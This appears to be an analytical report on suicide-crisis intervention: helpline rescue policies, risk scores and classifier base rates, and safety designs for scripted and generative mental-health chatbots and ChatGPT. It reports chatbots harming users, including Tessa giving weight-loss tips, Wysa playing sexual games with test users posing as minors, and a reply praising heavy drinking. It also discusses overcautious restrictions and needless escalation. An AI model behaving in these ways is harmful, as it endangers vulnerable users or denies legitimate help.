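988 Lifeline's *Why might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline utilize any sort of intervention…* (2024) explains why the service may override a person's refusal. People thinking about suicide are typically ambivalent, and those who contact a suicide prevention service appear to be. Severe distress can stop them from seeing other ways to relieve their pain, and psychosis or substance use can further impair their judgment. A week later, they might not stand by a refusal made in that state.

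988 openly acknowledges the harms of involuntary dispatch. Its counselors learn that police are armed, that encounters with people in crisis can end in injury or death, and that the dangers are greater for groups such as Black, Indigenous, LGBTQ and disabled people. An unwanted rescue can also leave someone traumatized, in debt for an ambulance, and unwilling to ask for help again. 988 bases its policy on a literature review and expert consensus, but cites no study showing that involuntary dispatch prevents deaths. A randomized trial would be very hard to justify ethically.

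Trans Lifeline, a US hotline with only trans operators, refuses to send emergency services to suicidal callers without their consent. Its *Why No Non-consensual Intervention?* lists three circumstances in which the hotline will call the authorities: the caller asks for it, there is a credible threat to someone else, or child abuse laws require it. Trans Lifeline argues that a forced rescue can worsen the problems that make its callers suicidal. Police or hospital staff may mistreat them, a bill may cost them their housing, and officers at the door may reveal to a young person's family that they are trans.

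Other services also leave the decision to the caller. *Moral Dilemmas in Helpline Rescue Policies* (Mishara and Weisstub, 2024) contrasts the US network with the Samaritans in the UK, who respect a caller's right to decide to die by suicide. Sweden's volunteer-run Suicide Line treats its users as ultimately responsible for themselves, according to *Users' Perspectives on Crisis Helplines in Relation to Professional Mental Health Services*.

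Trans Lifeline's evidence is mainly about people who avoid crisis lines. In its 2015 survey of about 800 trans people, around 70% had never called a suicide hotline, and more than half of those said they had felt unsafe calling one in a crisis. The survey can't show how many would have called a line that promised not to send anyone, or whether they would have been safer for it. Trans Lifeline also reports better results from its approach but gives no figures. Leigh and colleagues, whose work Trans Lifeline helped fund, interviewed 26 people with experience of mental health crises. Some described choosing carefully what to disclose because a wrong answer might bring the police. If that is common, a policy of involuntary rescue makes counselors' assessments less accurate, even for callers who would never come close to having anyone sent to them.

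The best causal evidence on coercion comes from hospitals. In *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy studied people in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whom relatives, police or others had referred for psychiatric evaluation. Some emergency physicians there hospitalize more readily than others, and patients are assigned to physicians almost at random. This let the researchers estimate the effect of hospitalization on "judgment call" patients, whom some physicians would hospitalize and others would release. Hospitalization raised these patients' probability of dying by suicide or overdose within three months by 1.0 percentage point, from 1.1%. It also raised their probability of being charged with a violent crime by 2.6 percentage points, from 3.3%. Lost earnings and housing may partly explain these increases.

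These are preliminary results from one county, and few of the patients would have come through a helpline. They also don't apply to patients every physician would hospitalize. Someone with a suicide attempt in progress is presumably in that group, and 988's case for overriding a refusal is strongest there. The case is considerably weaker when a counselor believes an attempt is likely soon, because those situations look more like the judgment calls in Pennsylvania.

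Trans Lifeline objects to coercion, but its rule on when to call someone is more rigid than 988's. Callers often ask whether it will call someone if they say how they feel. Its operators can answer "no" with three short exceptions, while a 988 counselor can honestly say only that it depends. Fixed rules have the advantage of being predictable, which matters a great deal to a person deciding how much to reveal. Researchers had no reason to measure this advantage in the therapy trials.

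### Guidelines with a clinician on call

Krisenchat is a German service that children and young adults can contact by WhatsApp or SMS at any hour. Its volunteer counselors have backgrounds in health or social work and follow guidelines with risk factors and screening questions. If a user seems acutely suicidal based on these guidelines, the counselor consults an on-call team of doctors, psychotherapists, psychologists and social workers, and together they decide on a response suited to that user.

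Kohls, Guenthner and colleagues (2022), in *Suicidal Ideation Among Children and Young Adults…*, analyzed 6,962 krisenchat users, of whom 1,444 (20.7%) had contacted the service about suicidal thoughts. These users averaged 6.0 sessions, compared with 3.2 for other users. They also wrote shorter messages, averaging 15 words, so a counselor learns about the danger piece by piece, much as a chatbot would.

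Among suicidal users who answered a feedback survey, 65% said the service had helped well or very well, about the same as among other users. Krisenchat didn't invite people whose chats had fewer than 30 messages to take the survey, which would exclude many who gave up early. Nobody measured whether users were safer afterwards or compared the on-call team with an alternative, so the study is evidence that the arrangement is workable and well liked, but not that it prevents suicide.

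### Why England's guideline rejects risk scores

Some tools replace part of this judgment with a score. A clinician adds up risk factors, or software analyzes medical records, to rate the patient as low, medium or high risk. *Self-harm*, a 2022 guideline from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), tells clinicians not to use such tools to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, and not to use scores or risk categories to decide who gets treatment or who goes home. Instead, clinicians should ask what the person needs and how to keep them safe, and summarize the person's risks in a way that can guide a treatment plan.

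The University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used to predict suicide risk* summarizes research in which most scales did no better than clinicians' or patients' own estimates, and some did considerably worse. Leigh and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 50 years of research by Franklin and colleagues (2017) as showing that trained professionals predicted suicide no better than a coin flip.

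That comparison needs some care when applied to a helpline, because prediction research mostly concerns long-term risk, while a counselor needs to know whether someone is in danger tonight and can ask them. In a companion meta-analysis from the same group, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues' *Demographics as predictors of suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (2017), the average study followed people for 9.4 years.

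A high-risk label is also usually wrong simply because suicide is rare. *Letter to Education Providers and Members of Psychological Professions Workforce Stakeholder Group* (2023), which urges therapists' organizations to follow NICE, gives risk tools a positive predictive value below 5%, meaning that fewer than 5% of the people flagged go on to have the outcome. Over 95% of the flags are therefore wrong. The letter instead describes the tools as "wrong over 95% of the time," which would also cover the people they don't flag. The tools may be right about nearly all of those people, although that is easy when almost nobody has the outcome.

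Risk assessments also label as low risk many people who later die by suicide. NB Medical's *Staying safe from suicide*, a summary of later NHS guidance, reports that 80% of the people who died by suicide while in contact with mental health services had been rated "low risk" at their last assessment. This can happen even if the high-risk group does have a higher suicide rate. Suppose that 5,000 of 100,000 patients are at high risk and 0.5% of them die by suicide, compared with 0.1% of the other 95,000. The high-risk group's rate is five times as high, but it accounts for 25 deaths and the low-risk group for 95, or 79% of the total. A clinic that offered help only to the high-risk group would miss most of the patients who died by suicide.

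Researchers who build prediction models object to how NICE reached its conclusion. In *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026) point out that NICE's recommendations rest on only two studies. Both compared the accuracy of different professionals, such as nurses and psychiatrists, and neither tested whether using a tool changes patient outcomes. NICE acknowledges this in its *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022) and says that its committee relied mostly on its own experience. The committee still decided that further research was not a priority. Seyedsalehi and Fazel find that hard to defend, particularly as NHS England has since extended the advice to all mental health practitioners.

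NICE's committee feared that services would use low scores to deny people care. Seyedsalehi and Fazel accept the concern, but reply that clinicians also deny care without scores, and nobody has tested which is worse. Fazel helped develop some of the models, but neither he nor Seyedsalehi wants services to adopt them before someone has tested their effect on patients.

Unlike questionnaires, machine learning models that estimate suicide risk from medical records don't depend on patients' answers. *Implementing Machine Learning Models for Suicide Risk Prediction in Clinical Practice* (Bentley, Zuromski and colleagues, 2022) notes that up to three-quarters of patients who die by suicide deny suicidal thoughts at their last health care visit. Most of the 40 hospital clinicians in the study's focus groups welcomed such models, but they worried about legal liability and about alerts they would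 learn to ignore. More than half already received too many alerts.

A chatbot's classifier differs somewhat from the tools NICE rejects, because it flags what a person has written today rather than forecasting who will die. A mistake does little harm if the flag only adds an offer of help. But if the chatbot withholds the crisis line from everyone without a flag, the company is using a score to decide who gets help, which is the danger that worried NICE's committee.

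### How many flags are right

The earlier example of a chatbot classifier showed that most flags can be wrong. The same arithmetic shows which improvements would help. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom the classifier flags, and *specificity* is the share of people without it whom the classifier does not flag. If the classifier kept its specificity of 99% but had a sensitivity of 90% instead of 95%, it would flag 1,350 of the 1,500 users with explicit signs. With the same 9,985 wrong flags, the total would be 11,335 flags, of which about 12% would be right.

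Better sensitivity would barely change this percentage. Even if the classifier caught all 1,500 people, only 13% of its flags would be correct, though catching the extra 150 would still matter. Raising the specificity to 99.9% instead would make about 57% of flags correct.

The base rate makes even more difference. The table applies the same calculation to krisenchat, where a much higher share of users are suicidal, and to a real model from *Machine learning model to predict mental health crises from electronic health records* (Garriga, Mas and colleagues, 2022). That model predicts whether psychiatric patients in Birmingham, England, will have any kind of mental health crisis in the next 28 days.

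| Setting | Base rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, hypothetical classifier | 0.15% | 90% | 99% | 12% |
| Chatbot, better classifier | 0.15% | 90% | 99.9% | 57% |
| Krisenchat users, hypothetical classifier | 20.7% | 90% | 99% | 96% |
| Psychiatric patients, Garriga and colleagues' model | 4.0% | 58% | 85% | 14% |

A classifier whose flags are wrong seven times out of eight on a general chatbot would almost always be right when it flagged someone on a crisis line, because suicidal thoughts are far more common there. Krisenchat counts any suicidal thoughts, while OpenAI's figure covers explicit planning or intent, but the gap between their rates is far too large for that difference to explain. The higher rate on crisis lines is also why 988 can sensibly require its counselors to ask everyone about suicide, while a chatbot that asked every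 user would be tiresome.

A model can be useful even when a low percentage of its flags are correct. Garriga and colleagues gave clinicians lists of the patients with the highest predicted risk, and the clinicians found the predictions useful in 64% of cases, either for managing their caseload or for reducing the risk of a crisis. A flag only prompted someone to look at a patient's file and would not be enough reason to send an ambulance.

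### The probability that justifies acting

A simple formula connects the chance that a flag is right to the action it should trigger. Let *p* be the probability that the person is in danger. Let *B* be the benefit of escalating when they are, and *C* the cost of escalating when they aren't, both measured in the same units and compared with not escalating. On average, escalation then gains *pB* and loses (1 − *p*)*C*. It is worthwhile when

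*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, and therefore

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*).

The threshold is 50% if a needless escalation does as much harm as a needed one does good, and 1% if the good is 99 times the harm. Because the threshold depends on the action, a company that uses one cutoff for every kind of escalation will get at least some of them wrong. The invented numbers below illustrate how much the thresholds for a helpline link and a police visit can differ.

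| | Helpline link | Police visit |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if needless (*C*) | 1 | 300 |
| Benefit if needed (*B*) | 99 | 700 |
| Threshold, *C* / (*C* + *B*) | 1% | 30% |
| Average result at *p* = 12% | Gain of 11 | Loss of 180 |

The police visit has a much larger benefit in this example, because officers can reach someone who would never tap a link. But it needs far stronger evidence, because a needless visit does 300 times as much harm as a needless link. With the first classifier, the company should show the link to everyone flagged but not send police to any of them. It also shouldn't show the link to every user all the time, because the base rate of 0.15% is below the link's 1% threshold.

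The better classifier's 57% doesn't by itself justify a police visit, because *p* has to be the probability of the danger that the visit is meant to prevent. The classifier detects explicit signs of planning or intent, but police are for imminent danger. If one in ten of the correctly flagged users were in imminent danger, *p* would be 5.7%, far below 30%.

Estimating *B* and *C* is harder than doing the algebra. A link has no benefit if the person doesn't follow it, however much danger they are in. Hospitalization seems to have done more harm than good on average for the judgment-call patients in Pennsylvania, and no choice of threshold can make such an action worthwhile. The formula also leaves out a harm that Trans Lifeline considers central. Some people who know that a service may send police will stay away or hide what they feel, even if the service never sends anyone to them. A company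 would have to count that harm against the policy as a whole, because evaluating each decision separately would miss it.

Asking a direct question can change *p* before anyone has to act. Suppose the chatbot asks all 11,335 flagged users whether they are thinking of ending their lives, and 80% of those with real signs say yes, along with 2% of the others. The probability then rises from 12% to 84% for those who say yes and falls to 2.7% for those who say no. But if only a quarter of the people with real signs say yes, as the figure from Bentley and colleagues suggests can happen in health care, a "no" lowers the probability only to about 9%.

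So if a classifier flags the five-in-the-morning message and the writer replies, "No, I just can't face work," the chatbot can believe them enough to continue with the email, but given these numbers it should still include the link.

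## Scripted and generative support chatbots in trials and in use

A 988 counselor has to ask about suicide but can choose the wording. In a scripted chatbot, the wording is fixed too, because staff wrote it in advance. The best-known example was Woebot, which launched in 2017 and offered cognitive behavioral therapy exercises to people with low mood or anxiety. Its maker counted 1.5 million users, according to CBS News.

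### How a scripted bot works

Writers at the company wrote every line that Woebot could send, and clinicians reviewed their work. Conversations followed a large decision tree. Users could type freely, but the software used their text only to choose a prepared branch. In an example from Woebot Health (2024), a user writes that they're worried their coworkers don't like them. A classifier labels this as anxiety and relationship problems, and Woebot asks whether that sounds right before it suggests an exercise. The bot tailors its response as the Swedish internet therapists did, by selecting from prewritten parts.

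A generative chatbot composes each reply a word or part of a word at a time, so the user is the first person to read it. Nicholas Jacobson of Therabot, who has built both scripted and generative bots, compares the scripted kind to a cable company's phone menu. A scripted bot can't say anything its developers didn't intend, but they have to anticipate every turn a conversation might take. A Scientific American reporter encountered this limit with Woebot and a similar bot, Wysa, which responded in much the same way whatever the problem was.

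Woebot also followed a script in a crisis. When a classifier detected concerning language, Woebot asked whether the user would like a list of helplines and emergency numbers, and then offered exercises for coping with upsetting thoughts. Nobody at the company reviewed the flagged messages as they came in.

The wording of this offer was reasonable, but the bot could make it at the wrong time. Lilly Payne, a user with obsessive-compulsive disorder, told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that she had typed the word "suicide" because she feared she might one day think about taking her life. She did not want to die, but Woebot treated her as though she were in danger. She thinks this response could have made things worse if she hadn't already had therapy. Alison Darcy, Woebot's founder, replied that the app was not intended for people with OCD or as a crisis service. That may be true,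 but the app still had to respond to anyone who opened it.

Scripted chatbots also missed emergencies. *Safety*, an online chapter on mental health technology, describes a 2018 BBC test in which a reporter posed as a child suffering sexual abuse. Neither Woebot nor Wysa told the reporter to seek emergency help, and England's Children's Commissioner concluded that the chatbots were not fit for children.

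### Woebot's evidence and its closure

In the first Woebot trial, published in 2017, Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile randomly assigned 70 young adults to two weeks with either Woebot or an electronic book about depression. Depression symptoms fell 0.44 standard deviations more with Woebot, while anxiety fell about equally in both groups. This is a respectable result for a cheap program, but the trial was short and one of the researchers had founded the company that makes Woebot. Since the book couldn't converse, the trial can't show whether people benefited from the exercises or from having something to talk to.

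Woebot Health later tested a version of its chatbot in which a language model wrote part of the conversation. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 160 adults to use either a scripted Woebot or a partly generative one for two weeks. Both versions had the same few exercises and the same crisis classifier. If the classifier flagged a message, Woebot offered to show the user helplines, and the language model never received the message. The generative version also had software that redirected off-topic messages and checked each reply before sending it.

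When asked whether the chatbot had summarized their problem correctly, users of the generative version said yes 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the scripted version. But the two groups were about equally satisfied and felt about as close to the bot. They may not have noticed much difference between the versions. In the generative group, 66% correctly guessed which version they had, compared with 34% in the scripted group, which is what would happen if two-thirds of each group guessed "generative."

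Staff reviewed all 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke the rules against diagnosing, giving medical advice, using offensive language or answering off-topic questions. But these rules did not cover every kind of bad reply. One that passed told a user who mentioned being hungover that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories."

Zero failures in 2,207 replies is also compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 1 in 740, assuming the replies were independent. Participants received about 27 generated replies each, so at that rate a million similar users would see about 37,000 failures.

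The trial excluded anyone who had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent, or who had attempted suicide in the past year. The classifier still flagged at least one message from about 25% of the generative group and 17% of the scripted group, but Campellone and colleagues don't report how many of those flags were correct. Woebot Health paid for the trial and employed all the researchers.

Woebot Health retired its app on June 30, 2025 (HLTH, *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App*, 2025). In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given its program for postpartum depression a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review but is not an approval. Darcy attributed the closure to the cost and difficulty of meeting regulatory demands (Aguilar, *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, 2025). She also argued that AI was moving faster than the FDA could regulate it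 (STAT, *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down*, 2025). The closure is not evidence that the scripts had stopped helping people. An FDA advisory committee discussed generative mental health devices in November 2025.

### What happened to Tessa

Tessa began as a scripted program for preventing eating disorders. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft of Washington University in St. Louis and her colleagues developed the content, and a company called Cass ran it on its chatbot platform. In a trial published in 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to Tessa or a waitlist. Three months later, concerns about weight and body shape had fallen about 0.2 standard deviations more in the Tessa group than in the waitlist group, and a similar difference remained at six months. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US nonprofit, offered the bot to the public.

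Cass then added a generative AI question-and-answer feature to its platform. In the spring of 2023, NEDA announced that it would close its human-staffed helpline, which drew much more attention to Tessa. By the end of May, users were reporting that the bot had given them weight-loss tips, including advice on counting calories. This kind of dieting had contributed to some users' eating disorders. NEDA took Tessa offline, saying the bot had given "information that was harmful and unrelated to the program."

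NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, told NPR that nobody had informed NEDA of the changes and that it would not have approved them. Michiel Rauws, who ran Cass, said the changes were part of NEDA's contract.

Even if Rauws is right about the contract, NEDA's permission would not have made the new feature safe. The trial tested a particular set of sentences, so its results could not show that sentences a model composed later were safe. If Thompson is right, NEDA was also recommending a program whose contents it could no longer check. Either way, someone should have asked the upgraded bot obvious questions, such as how to lose weight, and had the authority to delay the release if it answered badly.

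The same problem can arise without a dispute. Wysa and Youper, another therapy app, also built their reputations on earlier, more scripted systems. In 2026, Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates technology for families, judged both apps an unacceptable risk to young people. It found that Wysa played adult sexual games with test users who posed as 13-year-olds, and that it celebrated behaviors typical of eating disorders. Favorable studies of the older versions don't establish that the current ones are safe for young people.

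### Therabot and the people watching it

Therabot was generative from the start of its trial. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) reports on 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or generalized anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to use Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waitlist. Symptoms of all three conditions fell more in the Therabot group, by roughly 0.6 to 0.9 standard deviations depending on the condition and time of measurement. Participants used Therabot for more than six hours on average.

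These effects are large, but they don't show that Therabot works twice as well as Woebot did in 2017, because Woebot's comparison group was given something to read while Therabot's was only put on a waitlist. Comparison with a waitlist also can't separate the benefit of tailored replies from that of structured exercises, regular attention or the expectation of getting better.

The trial excluded people who were actively suicidal, manic or psychotic. Its chatbot also had much more human supervision than most. Jacobson says in Hepburn's *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now* that his team monitored every message to and from the bot in near real time, whether or not a classifier had flagged it. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice.

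The trial therefore tested Therabot together with a team that read everything it wrote. This was sensible for a first trial, but a company that released the bot without the team would be changing a tested protocol, much as Cass did. Jacobson expects future trials to rely more on classifiers, because constant monitoring would be too expensive to offer widely. The underlying models used in the trial, versions of Falcon and Llama 2, have since been superseded. The team tries to keep the bot's behavior stable by training each new model on the same expert-written material.

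### The same model with different guidance

Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues (2025), in *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression*, tested how much a generative model's instructions matter, which the trials of Woebot, Tessa and Therabot don't show. They studied 60 Afghan women, most of them university students, living under Taliban restrictions on work and education. One group chatted for an hour with GPT-4 without added instructions. Another chatted with GPT-4 after the researchers had instructed it to listen supportively, use simple language, respect each woman's choices, and avoid pushy questions or prompting her to recall trauma. The third group was put on a waiting list. A week later, the women repeated a questionnaire that scores anxiety and depression together from 0 to 42.

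| Group (20 women each) | Score before | Score a week later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with supportive instructions | 19.65 | 17.05 | −2.60 |
| GPT-4 without instructions | 17.35 | 20.50 | +3.15 |
| Waitlist | 18.55 | 20.20 | +1.65 |

For example, when a participant said she felt depressed, the uninstructed model wrote that it was "unable to provide the help that you need" and offered little beyond a suggestion to talk to a professional or someone she trusted. The supportive version also recommended a professional, but it reassured her first and then invited her to keep talking.

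The trial doesn't establish that the uninstructed model made women worse, because the waitlist group's scores rose too, and the two groups ended within 0.3 points of each other. There is stronger evidence that the supportive instructions helped, but it comes from 20 women and a single conversation, and the trial can't show which of the instructions mattered.

The supportive chatbot was also less individualized than it sounds, because neither version remembered a woman's earlier messages, even within the same session. Its advantage came from better general guidance, which the researchers had written with Afghan women in mind, and not from having more information about each woman. Companies may therefore be able to make a chatbot's replies warmer by giving it a guideline.

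*GenAI-DBT* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a more structured chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned 45 students in China to practice mindfulness for 30 days using a web page, the same page with a general chatbot, or a chatbot that drew on dialectical behavior therapy (DBT), a treatment originally developed for people with chronic suicidal behavior. The DBT chatbot chose a skill, set up a practice scenario from the student's own life and gave feedback.

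The three groups did not differ significantly in mindfulness, difficulty managing emotions or reported mood. With 13 to 15 students per group at the end, the trial could have detected only a very large difference. Students used the DBT chatbot more, meeting the target of four sessions in 71% of weeks, compared with 53% for the web page and 42% for the general chatbot. Its users also wrote more positively by the end of a session than students with the general chatbot, perhaps only because the exercises encouraged positive language.

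Some students disliked the structure. One found the DBT chatbot mechanical because it was "always pushing the steps forward," where a therapist might have paused. Another complained that different questions got similar answers, much as the Scientific American reporter had found with scripts. A generative model can evidently sound scripted if its instructions are rigid enough. The DBT chatbot added progress rewards as well as therapy content, and some students said the rewards kept them going, so the extra use may have had little to do with the therapy.

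The trial of Flourish, a well-being app with a generative chatbot called Sunnie, was much larger but addressed a simpler question. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 students at three US colleges to use the app for six weeks or to wait. By the end, students with the app reported 0.33 standard deviations more positive emotion and did slightly better on loneliness, belonging and resilience. The app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress.

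Most of the students weren't ill, so there was less room for symptoms to improve. The gains in well-being are less certain than the sample size might suggest, because Cachia and colleagues tested eight main outcomes and none of the differences in how the groups changed over time would survive a strict correction for testing that many. Two of the researchers work for the company and a third owns shares in it. Because the comparison group had no app, the trial can't show whether Sunnie's personalized suggestions did better than a fixed list of the same activities would have.

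### Fixed crisis steps around a generative model

Several of these systems are hybrids. Software or staff follow a fixed procedure in a crisis, and a model writes most of the other replies. Boit and Patil (2025), in *A Prompt Engineering Framework for Large Language Model–Based Mental Health Chatbots*, propose another hybrid, MIND-SAFE, but have not yet tested it. The designs differ in how they detect danger and in what they let the model do once they detect it.

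| System | Trigger | Fixed step | Role of the generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative Woebot | Classifier detects clear intent or recent action | Offer a list of helplines | Never receives the flagged message |
| Therabot | Classifiers grade the risk | Flashing crisis button and alert to staff | Keeps replying, with training for crises |
| DBT chatbot | The model itself rates the risk as high | Signal to stop the session | Stops |
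| Flourish | Separate scanner detects risky language | Safety check, then crisis resources if warranted, and human review | Continues to handle ordinary conversation |
| MIND-SAFE | Keywords and a risk score | Crisis line or alert to a therapist | Bypassed |

Woebot and MIND-SAFE keep flagged messages away from the model, so it can't write a harmful reply to them. But messages that the classifier misses still reach the model. Woebot's developers trained their classifier to detect a clear intent to harm oneself or others, or a recent act. The five-in-the-morning message contains neither, so the model would have to recognize the ambiguity and ask about it. A hybrid therefore needs good guidance for its generative part as well. The DBT chatbot's instructions define a middle level of risk for indirect signs of self-harm but don't require any particular action when the model detects one.

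Another weakness of the DBT chatbot is that the same model writes the replies and rates the danger. If it misreads a message, it will probably both reply badly and fail to stop the session. A separate classifier can also make mistakes, but it provides a second chance to catch the problem.

Boit and Patil want a trigger that misses as few emergencies as possible, which requires a low threshold. A low threshold is reasonable when the trigger only shows a button beside the conversation. It's harder to justify when the trigger takes the conversation away from the model, because people like Payne would then lose the tailored reply they needed. The threshold should be higher when a false alarm would do more harm, so a hybrid could use a low threshold for showing a helpline and a higher one for bypassing the model.

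Trials have not yet shown which of these arrangements is safest in a crisis, partly because the trials of the generative Woebot, Therabot and the DBT chatbot all excluded many of the people most likely to need the fixed step. Campellone and colleagues suggest removing safeguards one at a time to measure what each contributes. Researchers could do that fairly safely with the filter for off-topic messages, but switching off the crisis classifier for half the participants would be hard to justify.

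## ChatGPT and OpenAI's written standards for distress

Researchers testing Woebot or Therabot could exclude people at high risk of suicide. OpenAI can't do that with ChatGPT, because someone who came for help with a cover letter may later write that they want to die. Since 2025 the company has worked with clinicians to write increasingly detailed standards for these conversations, and has trained its models to follow them.

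### From a hotline to a taxonomy

In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT directed users who expressed suicidal intent to crisis hotlines. OpenAI did not report these users to the police, and OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* gave privacy as the reason. When users threatened other people, however, human reviewers read the conversations and could refer an imminent threat of serious harm to law enforcement.

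That October, OpenAI described a more systematic method. Staff map out the kinds of possible harm, then look for them in test conversations, real conversations and user research. Outside mental health experts review the resulting definitions and policies. OpenAI then trains the model, changes the product where necessary, and measures again whether unsafe replies have become rarer. It applied this method to psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on ChatGPT.

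For these areas, OpenAI wrote *taxonomies*, which describe what a type of sensitive conversation looks like and how the model should and shouldn't respond. The one on emotional reliance, for example, distinguishes healthy use from an attachment that crowds out a user's relationships or obligations. OpenAI published a sample reply to a user who likes talking to AI more than to real people. In it, ChatGPT thanks the user, says it is there to add to what the user gets from people, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier.

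More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors contributed, for instance by writing ideal replies or rating those of different models. In a revision of its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI also asked for closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. The five-in-the-morning message contains such a sign.

A taxonomy leaves the model much more freedom than Woebot had with its scripts, since nobody approves the model's sentences in advance. The taxonomy is closer to a treatment manual that sets out aims and examples. But a therapist can decide to depart from a manual, while OpenAI trains the model until its replies usually match the standard.

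The standard on emotional reliance may also conflict with OpenAI's commercial interests. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* cites a leaked January 2025 strategy paper that described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT.

### What the compliance rates measure

OpenAI reported large improvements between the version of GPT-5 it released on August 15, 2025 and the one it released on October 3.

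| Measure | Psychosis and mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant replies in difficult tests, August | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Compliant replies in difficult tests, October | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Estimated fall in noncompliant replies in real use | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies compared with the older GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

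The tests probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI deliberately chose conversations that its existing models were likely to handle badly, which puts the older model at a disadvantage. Suppose two equally good models each fail in 10% of conversations, but never in the same ones. On a test made up only of the first model's failures, the first would score 0% and the second 100%.

The effect here must be smaller, since the August model passed many of the tests, but the real-use estimates fit this explanation. Noncompliant replies about psychosis and mania fell by 89% in the tests (from 73% to 8%) but by only 65% in real use. For suicide and self-harm, they fell by similar amounts, 61% in the tests and 65% in real use. The clinicians' ratings can't confirm or rule out this explanation because the clinicians used a different model for comparison.

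A reply can also be "compliant" without being much help to anyone. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), released the same day, gives the scores for psychosis and emotional reliance to another decimal place and calls the measure "not_unsafe." A reply passes if a language model acting as grader finds nothing in it that OpenAI's policies disallow.

The scores also don't measure whether a user contacted the helpline, told a friend or was still safe a week later. Every test conversation contained signs of trouble, so the scores are a poor measure of needless escalation. A model that recommended 988 to every user, distressed or not, might score very well.

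The clinicians who rated replies as desirable or undesirable agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI describes this agreement as fair but doesn't report what share of replies the clinicians rated desirable, which affects how often they would agree by chance. If each clinician had rated 80% of the replies desirable at random, two of them would have agreed 68% of the time.

Two clinicians would disagree about roughly a quarter of these replies, but OpenAI still has to label each one compliant or not under its taxonomy. A compliance rate of 91% means that the model usually gave an answer OpenAI accepts, not that 91% of clinicians would have approved.

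### Which model should answer

In September 2025, OpenAI also began routing some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models such as GPT-5 Thinking, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*. These models work through a problem before they reply, and OpenAI said they applied its safety guidelines more consistently.

A month later, the router was sending some conversations in the opposite direction. Digitpatrox's *OpenAI confirms GPT-5 is now better at handling mental and emotional distress* reported that only GPT-5 Instant, the faster default model, had received the October update, and that the router now sent GPT-5 Thinking conversations to Instant if the user showed signs of distress.

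Test scores help explain the change. The table shows the percentage of replies with no disallowed content, using figures from OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A system card is a safety report that accompanies a model. "Mental health" here means delusions, psychosis and mania.

| Generation | Mental health, Instant | Mental health, Thinking | Self-harm, Instant | Self-harm, Thinking |
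|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (October version of Instant) | 94.4% | 46.6% | 89.3% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 88.3% | 68.4% | 92.5% | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.5% | 91.5% | 93.8% | 96.3% |

The self-harm scores in the first row cover only conversations about intent. In all three generations, the reasoning model did better on self-harm and Instant did better on mental health. A rule that sends everyone in distress to the same model would therefore have made some replies worse. To avoid this, the router would have to identify the kind of distress, which is harder than detecting distress.

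The differences on self-harm are small, though, and the measurements aren't very stable. The October version of Instant scored 93.3% on self-harm intent in the October addendum but 89.3% in the GPT-5.1 card. This variation is far too small to explain the gap of nearly 48 points on mental health.

Routing also has a downside for users, who can choose a model for its manner and then find another one answering just as the conversation turns personal. Because few users are in danger, a router will switch many people by mistake, and they get this disruption without any benefit. The article *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledging that the company's wider restrictions had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems."

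### Notes carried between conversations

A better taxonomy or router can't help if the warning sign appeared in an earlier conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced *safety summaries* to address this. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short, factual note about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT uses the note only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps it for a limited time. Clinicians advised on when to create these notes and how long ChatGPT should consider them.

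A note can change the estimated risk substantially. Suppose that 2% of people who send something like the five-in-the-morning message are in danger, and that they are 20 times as likely as the others to have written about suicidal intent the week before. For a sender who did, the odds of danger rise from 2:98 to 40:98, a probability of 29%, and an email to the boss is no longer the most urgent part of the reply.

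Safety summaries make the way a rule applies depend on the user's history, so two users can send identical messages and receive different replies under the same written policy. OpenAI trains the model to use this context to calm the conversation, withhold dangerous details or suggest something safer, while still helping with the safe parts of a request.

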